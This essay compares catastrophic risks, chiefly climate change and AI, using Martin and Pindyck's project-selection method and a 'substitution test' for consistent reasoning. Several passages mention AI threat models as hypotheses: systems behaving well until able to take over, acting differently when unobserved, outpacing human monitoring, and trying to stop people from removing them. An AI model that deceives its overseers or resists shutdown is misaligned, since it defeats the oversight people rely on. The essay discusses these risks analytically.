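In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless someone averts them, and each would halve consumption. Risk aversion, the η of Weitzman's theorem, is 2. If there were only one catastrophe, people would give up at most 33% of their consumption, now and in the future, to avert it. With two, they would give up 40% to avert just one of them, because the other would leave them poorer and make further losses more painful. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, which is less than the 80% reached by adding the two separate figures.

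Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Judged alone, each is worth averting, because averting it is worth 40%. But once someone has paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only a third of what remains, which is less than the 35% it costs. The best choice is therefore to avert only one, even though the two are identical.

Starting with the most valuable project and working down doesn't work either. Suppose there are three catastrophes. People would give up half of their consumption to avert the first, which costs a third. They would give up 37.5% to avert either of the others, which cost 20% each. Martin and Pindyck convert each benefit and cost into wellbeing, as B and K, and show that the best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

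(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / ((1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …)

The benefits add up but the costs multiply, so each further project has to clear a higher bar:

| Catastrophes averted | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

A government that could avert only one should choose the first, but if it can avert more than one, it should avert the other two instead.

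Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven real dangers, not including AI, using rough figures. With η, which measures risk aversion, at 2, society should avert a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it should also avert the climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. They assumed that a climate catastrophe had a 0.4% chance of happening each year and would cut consumption by about 20%, while bioterrorism was ten times as likely and would cut it by about 3%. People who are more averse to risk care more about rare, severe losses. Two governments that agree on the probabilities could therefore reach opposite conclusions about climate change. Martin and Pindyck call many of these inputs speculative and suggest running the calculation over ranges of values to find which inputs most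 need research.

The effect is strong only when the precautions together take up a large part of the economy. A government choosing between programmes that cost a few billion dollars each can still judge them separately with little error. The effect would matter for measures as large as replacing the world's energy system or giving up much of the economic growth that AI might bring. With Martin and Pindyck's method, a government can also treat dangers that share a remedy as a single catastrophe. Clean air would protect people from both natural and engineered pandemics, so ranking the remedy makes more sense than ranking the two kinds of pandemic.

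Extinction risks can interact in the opposite direction because they violate the assumption in Martin and Pindyck's main model that people survive each catastrophe and carry on with less. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other then raises it to 100%. The second removal is worth twice as much because saving people from one danger achieves little if the other kills them. The effect almost disappears with risks of 10% and 5%. Removing the 10% risk adds 9.5 percentage points to the chance of survival if the other danger remains and 10 points if it doesn't.

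## Testing whether climate change and AI are held to the same standard

Many people who fear climate change dismiss the risk from AI with arguments they would reject if applied to the climate, and some people who fear AI do the reverse. nescio13 (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, describes the two camps as almost completely distinct groups of scientifically literate people, and finds it peculiar that they interact so little. One can test whether someone holds both dangers to the same standard by swapping one for the other in their argument and seeing whether they still accept it.

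### The substitution test

The test has five steps:

1. Write out the argument, including any unstated premise, the outcome its author has in mind and the period it covers.
2. Replace the danger with another one and change nothing else.
3. Ask whether the author would accept the new argument.
4. If they wouldn't, ask which difference between the dangers explains this, and state that difference as a general rule.
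5. Apply the rule to a third danger.

The argument "AI has never wiped out humanity, so we can ignore that risk" assumes that people can ignore any disaster that has never happened. The same assumption would justify ignoring 6°C of warming, which no human has ever lived through. Someone who worries about the climate will probably object that established physics predicts warming but not an AI catastrophe. As a general rule, this would mean ignoring unprecedented disasters unless established physics predicts them. But physics predicts what nuclear weapons would do to cities, not whether anyone will start a nuclear war, so if the person fears nuclear war, they are not following that rule.

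The test includes a third danger because people can always find some difference between two things. Passing shows only that someone is consistent, since a person who panics about every danger would pass, as would one who dismisses them all.

### "It has never happened"

Climate scientists have a good reply to the objection that warming has never destroyed civilization. The air now holds more carbon dioxide than at any time in at least two million years, so all of recorded history took place under different conditions. People who worry about AI can make the same argument, because humans have never shared the planet with machines more capable than themselves. Anyone who accepts the argument for one danger should accept it for the other.

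Neither climate change nor AI has a record of past catastrophes to forecast from, so forecasts of both depend on other evidence. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and thermometers show the warming that followed emissions. This evidence makes further warming and severe damage close to certain if emissions continue. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no evidence as solid.

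However, the physics gives much less support to predictions of human extinction. A comment on *Climate change problem profile* says that essentially no serious researcher sees a significant chance that climate change will directly cause extinction. The debate is about indirect routes, such as warming that makes other dangers worse. So known physics is a good reason to be more confident about climate damage than about AI damage, but it doesn't show that climate change is more likely to cause extinction.

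Climate change and AI also differ in their measured trends. One critic of AI worries argues that sceptics came to accept climate change because the theory correctly predicted that gradual warming would bring gradually increasing harm. The critic says that if superintelligent AI is going to be terrible, AI that is not quite superintelligent should already be pretty bad.

That demand is fair for anyone who expects harm to grow steadily as AI becomes more capable, and they could cite the Hugging Face break-in. But some people expect AI systems to behave well until they are strong enough to take over. A climate scientist who said that warming would stay harmless until it suddenly killed everyone would need very good evidence. Climate scientists do make milder claims of this kind about tipping points, and they support them with physics and signs of past ice-sheet collapse. People who expect a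 sudden AI takeover should offer comparable evidence, such as experiments in which AI systems behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

### "The models are untested"

*How we have mischaracterized climate risk* (2022), a post on Judith Curry's blog, argues that "irreducible uncertainties" and complicated links between causes hinder ordinary climate risk management. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues much the same about AI. It accepts near-term forecasts but says unknowns grow exponentially further into the future, making it impractical to plan around long-term ones. It favors working on present problems instead.

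If that argument were applied to climate change instead of AI, it would be a reason not to plan for the sea level in 2100. The essay would presumably reject that conclusion, since it lists climate change among the more pressing matters that talk of AI extinction could crowd out.

Someone accused of holding AI to a stricter standard than climate change could fairly answer that scientists have tested climate models. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched later measurements, and 14 did after correcting for differences between the projected and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. No model of AI takeover has a comparable record.

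However, these tests cover about a degree of warming and don't show how societies would cope with five. *The most important climate change uncertainty* points out that economic models of climate change leave out war and mass migration because these are so hard to model, so they can't reasonably estimate how likely either is. Its author doubts that we can learn anything meaningful about the risk of collapse from such models, but adds that this is no reason to think the risk is very high.

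For both climate change and AI, the evidence is better for the early steps towards disaster than for the later ones. Scientists can forecast how emissions affect temperature and, less well, how temperature affects harvests, but not whether failed harvests would bring down governments. Researchers can extrapolate how computing power affects what AI systems can do, but cannot forecast whether people would lose control of them. Someone who rejects AI catastrophe because the models of it are untested should also give up the claim that warming will end civilization, but can still claim that it will ruin crops.

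Having only untested models is also no reason to expect a good result. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant forecasts its income by assuming half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designs it to carry ten times the expected traffic. Planners who build sea walls for the highest plausible sea level are reasoning like the engineer, but if they then say it is cautious to assume that AI will change little, they are reasoning like the accountant.

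### "Earlier predictions of doom failed"

Pinker begins his November 2026 essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, and remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away. He adds that 2027 was only the authors' most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In the scenario, AI kills most people in mid-2030, so everyone being alive at the end of 2027 would not disprove the prediction of extinction.

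Climate activists have had similar trouble with dates. In 2018 Greta Thunberg shared a claim that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. Her critics have mocked it as a failed prophecy since the five years ran out, but that was the deadline for giving up fossil fuels. The claim gave no date for the extinction, which is a defect because nothing observed so far could have refuted it.

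Someone who laughs at one of these examples and makes excuses for the other is holding climate change and AI to different standards. Asking which kinds of forecast have failed is more useful. Most of the temperature projections that Hausfather's team checked did well, and the technical claims in *What 2026 Looks Like* held up better than its political and cultural ones. The record for both dangers therefore supports trusting forecasts of temperature or AI ability more than forecasts of how society will react.

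A fair count would also include failed reassurances, such as superforecasters' estimate of a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. It would leave out statements that were never really predictions. In *Distant disasters*, Schubert (2026) suggests imagining that the same catastrophes threaten a distant civilization that we can watch but not help. He thinks most people would be more optimistic about its response than about ours, because many claims that humanity will respond uselessly are warnings or expressions of political dissatisfaction. He concedes that a committed pessimist may remain just as gloomy after this exercise.

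### "Even a small chance is too much"

The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Dick Cheney, then US vice president, applied a version of this argument to terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. In 2009 the columnist Thomas Friedman applied the same reasoning to climate change in a column called "Going Cheney on Climate". Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% or more could make the same argument about AI.

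Accepting all three versions causes trouble because the measures can conflict. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would lower the chance of extinction from AI from 1% to 0.8%, but would also slow research on clean energy and so raise the chance of a climate disaster that kills 800 million people from 2% to 2.5%. Cheney's rule forbids both delaying and not delaying, since either choice leaves at least a 1% chance of catastrophe. Comparing expected deaths does give an answer. With a world population of 8 billion, the delay would prevent 16 million expected deaths from AI and add 4 million from climate change, so it would be worthwhile. If it lowered the AI risk only to 0.98%, it would prevent just 1.6 million and do more harm than good.

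Thorstad makes a related objection, which he calls the naming game, to arguments that rest on small chances of enormous stakes. He models it on the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager: if one god might reward belief forever, another might punish it forever. People can name such possibilities endlessly, so they have to argue about which are more plausible.

In a weaker version of the argument, even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a precaution that removes enough of that chance at a reasonable price. Friedman compared climate policy to insurance, and people buy insurance against unlikely fires without spending their whole income on it. This version works equally well for terrorism, warming and AI. It requires an estimate of what the precaution would achieve, which people can skip when they use the original slogan.

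### Speed, control and the outcome in question

*AI 2027* and ordinary climate forecasts describe disasters that unfold at very different speeds. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI spends about three months filling the prairies and icecaps with factories, then kills most people within hours. According to *Climate change and longtermism*, a report by John Halstead, the sea will most likely rise by 75 cm this century under current policies, and by ten metres over 10,000 years. A slower disaster gives people more time to notice and correct mistakes, which is a legitimate reason to think warming is unlikely to cause extinction.

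nescio13 argues that the fear a danger inspires depends partly on whether the people responsible can monitor it in time to act. With AI systems that help to build their successors, nobody may be able to follow the steps fast enough to catch a threat. Someone who is reassured about the climate because it changes slowly should therefore be more worried about AI if they expect it to change fast. Slowness isn't wholly reassuring either, because much of the carbon dioxide people emit today will still be in the air centuries from now.

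Whether people can control a danger is harder to judge. A popular reply to worries about AI is "we can always switch it off". The equivalent reply about climate change is "we can always stop burning coal", but people have been able to do that for decades and still burn enormous amounts of it. nescio13 thinks fear about the climate persists because people disagree over who should pay and what kind of society they want. Rival companies and governments could disagree about switching off a profitable AI system for the same reasons.

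Halting the training of the most advanced AI systems would disrupt far fewer lives than ending the use of fossil fuels, because only a few companies train them. But a sufficiently capable AI system might try to stop people from removing it, a problem that doesn't arise with carbon dioxide.

Many comparisons of the two dangers go wrong because they use outcomes of different severity. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* compares a climate catastrophe that is probably already under way with human extinction. The climate catastrophe is severe damage, so an AI harm of similar size would be a better match. In *The Spectator*, Sean Thomas makes the opposite mistake. He writes that AI doom will be vastly worse than the most pessimistic climate forecast, but he describes the climate threat as more hurricanes, perhaps a flooded London, and millions of people on the move, when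 climate pessimists have forecast far worse.

Benthall makes the common point that ordinary harms from AI are far more likely than extinction. Heatwaves are also far more likely than 6°C of warming, but few people would tell climate scientists to stop studying extreme warming for that reason.

### People who fear warming and dismiss AI

Gowers explained in October 2026 how he moved away from this position. He pictures arguments in layers. The bottom layer holds the arguments that occur to people when they first consider a subject, the next holds the usual replies, and so on. He finds it disheartening when climate deniers repeat a bottom-layer argument even though anyone can find the reply in seconds. Then he realized that until recently his own arguments against AI risk had also come from the bottom layer.

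Gowers's main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He raised it with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never released. Gowers suspects this was because he had said little that could interest Yudkowsky. He had avoided reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because he was afraid of what it might oblige him to do, but he finished it within 24 hours of getting a copy.

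Gowers applies the same standard to climate change and AI. He asks only that people who dismiss the AI risk know the replies to their reasons and have answers to them. This is a modest change that doesn't depend on any view of how large the risk is, and Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular view. The existence of a reply doesn't make it a good one, and the evidence behind the replies differs. The standard replies to climate deniers rest on a century and a half of measurements, whereas the reply to the argument about wants rests on theory and on experiments with systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

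Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argued the same month that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of AI extinction on the public. He thinks the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" of the debate more than the probabilities. Climate deniers similarly accuse scientists of spreading alarm to win grants. The cases differ in that AI companies may benefit if people think their products are all-powerful, but calling those products deadly also invites regulation. In either case, the motives of people who warn of a danger don't show how large it is, and criticism of the framing can't support the prediction in Ball's title.

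The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem could apply to any danger with a sufficiently fat tail, and he acknowledged candidates besides climate change, including asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems. He felt that none was as worrying as climate change, but admitted that this was perhaps little more than intuition.

He did give an argument about genetically modified crops. Nature has tried countless combinations of genes over millions of years, and the wild plants that exist today are the ones that won. An engineered crop is therefore unlikely to escape and overwhelm them. He knew of no comparable safeguard against a rapid rise in greenhouse gases. Evolution hasn't tested the natural world against software more capable than humans either, so by this reasoning AI belongs with climate change and not with the crops. (Weitzman was writing around 2009, when AI systems could do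 very little.)

### People who fear AI and dismiss warming

Jacob Coxon wrote in a resignation post, "No other human activity poses this level of danger". Burning fossil fuels is a human activity, so supporting the claim requires estimating the climate risk as well as the AI risk. If "danger" means extinction, someone could defend the claim by pointing out that researchers know of ways people could survive even extreme warming. Calling the climate risk negligible is a stronger claim than calling it smaller than the AI risk.

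One critic took Halstead's work to imply a chance below 1 in 100,000 that runaway warming makes the Earth uninhabitable, and found such confidence hard to justify. If the science behind the estimate has a 1 in 100 chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were, model error alone contributes 1 in 100,000, which is enough to rule out a total below that figure. People who tell AI sceptics that nobody can be that sure about an untried technology should accept the same argument about a climate that nobody has experienced.

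Someone who puts extinction from AI at 5% would still rank it above warming after the correction, because even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from warming would be fifty times smaller. But the correction makes the climate risk too large to ignore, and warming can also kill enormous numbers of people without killing everyone. In 2023 Richards and colleagues estimated that 8°C to 12°C of warming by 2100 could starve about six billion people. A critic thinks this is far too high because Richards and colleagues assumed that farmers would not use any new land. Even one billion deaths, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of such warming, would mean 100,000 expected deaths.

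People who fear AI sometimes ask, "How would the world look different if AI wasn't going to kill everyone?" Ben Garfinkel, who compares AI with climate change at length in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, notes that people who ask this seem to start from a high probability and require evidence to bring it down. Most of them would find it odd if someone asked the same question about climate change, and would first want to hear why warming should kill everyone.

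People may also have a reasonable case for working on AI safety that doesn't depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Governments and companies already spend far more on reducing emissions than on making AI safe, so an extra researcher may achieve more in AI. Someone can accept this argument and still consider extreme warming a serious danger.

### Garfinkel on poorly understood risks

Garfinkel gives a reason why a sensible person might worry more about AI than about climate change even if both looked equally threatening at first. Suppose that when people first hear of a danger, and learn that many experts take it seriously, they give a 10% chance that it is a major threat to humanity's survival. If they could study it thoroughly, they would have about a 90% chance of ending up less worried.

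People can study climate change fairly well. They have precise concepts such as temperature and sea level, models with some proven validity, and evidence of how humans and other species coped with earlier climates. For AI, they have abstract arguments about vague concepts such as "intelligence", rough analogies, the behaviour of much weaker systems, and the single case of human evolution. Research has probably removed much of the initial worry about the climate, but nothing has been able to do the same for AI.

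In reply to a reader, Garfinkel compared this to playing two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being a machine that always pays and a 90% chance of being one that never does, and the player can't see the payouts. One machine has a model number and the other has no markings. The player can call the manufacturer about the first machine, and will most likely learn that it never pays. The player should then prefer the unmarked machine, although the two were equally good bets before the call.

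The 10% estimate for AI already reflects the expectation that further study will probably lower it. It is an average of a 90% chance that the danger is close to nothing and a 10% chance that it is real. Lowering the estimate now because study usually lowers such estimates would count the same expectation twice.

History provides some support for the premise. nescio13 says that 18th-century scientists worried the solar system might be unstable. Their work produced new mathematics, and the planets turned out to be safer than they had hoped. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people worried that overpopulation might soon threaten humanity's survival. Garfinkel says someone first hearing of this might reasonably have put the chance that overpopulation was a major risk at about 10%, though in hindsight it wasn't.

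But studying a risk can also make people more worried about it. Research in the 1980s suggested that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter, which made nuclear war look worse. The IPCC's reports have moved in both directions. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers became less worried about the highest emissions path, while the panel came to expect serious harm at lower levels of warming.

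The main objection to Garfinkel is that 10% is too generous. One commenter said that many things could make them think "hm, maybe that could be a huge threat", and that they would expect to drop about 99% of these after looking into them. If those end at 1% and the rest at certainty, the starting estimate should be

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

Garfinkel replied that he meant the 10% only for the most plausible candidates. For something like the collapse of honeybee populations, he would start below 1%. His short list of strong candidates might include nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation.

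This is a fair reply, but it shifts the dispute to who writes the list. A list of dangers that people still worry about will tend to omit those that research has already dismissed. Another commenter thought the 10% too low and said that 50% might not be unreasonable for a technology more powerful than humans. The same argument would have implied very high odds of extinction from the atomic bomb in 1945.

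### Thorstad's *Exaggerating the Risks*

David Thorstad's blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* argues that leading effective altruists have greatly overestimated many existential risks. He began with climate change because he considered it one of the easiest risks to study and thought Ord's widely quoted estimate of 1 in 1,000 was far too high. He planned to apply the lessons to risks that are harder to study, including AI.

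But even if Thorstad is right about the climate, one overestimate is weak evidence that the next estimate is also too high. If the correct starting estimate for strong candidates is 10%, study should clear 90% of them as not being real threats, compared with 98% if the correct estimate is 2%. One cleared candidate therefore favours the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 98/90, or about 1.09. It would take about 36 in a row to favour it by 20 to 1.

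One reader of Thorstad's climate posts defended Ord, saying he had started from a prior for human extinction and adjusted it, without attempting a detailed analysis of climate scenarios. Another objected that Thorstad had compared two effective altruists, Ord and Halstead, and neglected climate researchers outside the movement, who worry about harvests failing in several regions at once. Thorstad replied that he was quite concerned about the worst climate outcomes but thought extinction very unlikely even among them.

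Thorstad passes the substitution test better than most people in this debate, because he is sceptical about extinction from both climate change and AI. His review of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI put the risk at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. This leaves him open to the same objection as Halstead. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Carlsmith's reasoning is right and his own is wrong, the risk is at least 1 in 20,000, which is 250 times his figure.

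### How people judge several dangers at once

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher probabilities for AI risks also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. If people dismissed some dangers because they were preoccupied with others, we would expect the opposite pattern. The psychologist Elke Weber has proposed a trade-off of this kind for worry rather than probability estimates. She suggests that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one threat leaves less for others.

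Both findings could be right, because estimating a probability is different from feeling worried. A commenter on the tournament suggested that personality might explain part of the correlation, because anxious people start from a strong belief that the world is dangerous. The correlation could also arise because people who expect rapid progress in AI also expect AI to help terrorists design viruses, or because effective altruists picked up high estimates for several dangers from the same books.

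The correlation affects how to interpret a disagreement about AI. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1% from nuclear war and 5% from AI, while another puts them at 0.01% and 0.05%. Their AI estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both consider extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. They disagree about how fragile humanity is, so more facts about AI may not settle the dispute.

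The tournament left out climate risk, so it can't show whether people who fear AI also fear warming. The public ranks the two very differently from Ord. When a survey asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, 58% named climate change and about 9% named AI. These answers show which dangers come to mind, but someone who named climate change may still have thought extinction extremely unlikely.

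The legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied a similar mismatch in 2007. The United States had responded aggressively to terrorism and done very little about climate change. The Iraq War had already cost the country more than it would have expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on cutting emissions. He thought Americans were making a rough cost-benefit judgment, expecting action against terrorism to protect them soon at an acceptable cost, and action on the climate to be expensive and mostly help other people later.

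Sunstein argued that several habits of mind distorted this judgment. Terrorist attacks are easy to picture and have culprits who provoke outrage, and frightened people pay little attention to how improbable an attack is. Climate change has few of these features. A disaster caused by a rogue AI would have an obvious culprit and is easy to picture from films, but nobody can remember one because none has happened yet.

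People's values affect how they judge risks, as does vividness. In 2012 Dan Kahan and his colleagues published a study of 1,540 American adults. Those who knew more science and were better with numbers were slightly less concerned about climate change on average, and more divided, which is not what we would expect if public disagreement came from ignorance. Concern rose with these skills among people who favoured equality and collective action, and fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

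Kahan's explanation is that people use their reasoning skills to defend their own group's views. If so, clever people will also be good at inventing differences between climate change and AI when the substitution test shows them applying a double standard, so the third danger matters most for them.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given the same people matching arguments about climate change and AI, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could show each participant one of the four arguments, randomly choosing climate change or AI as the danger, and ask how convincing it is. Some weeks later, they could repeat the question with the same argument about the other danger. Participants who rated the two very differently would have to explain why, and then apply that explanation to nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.
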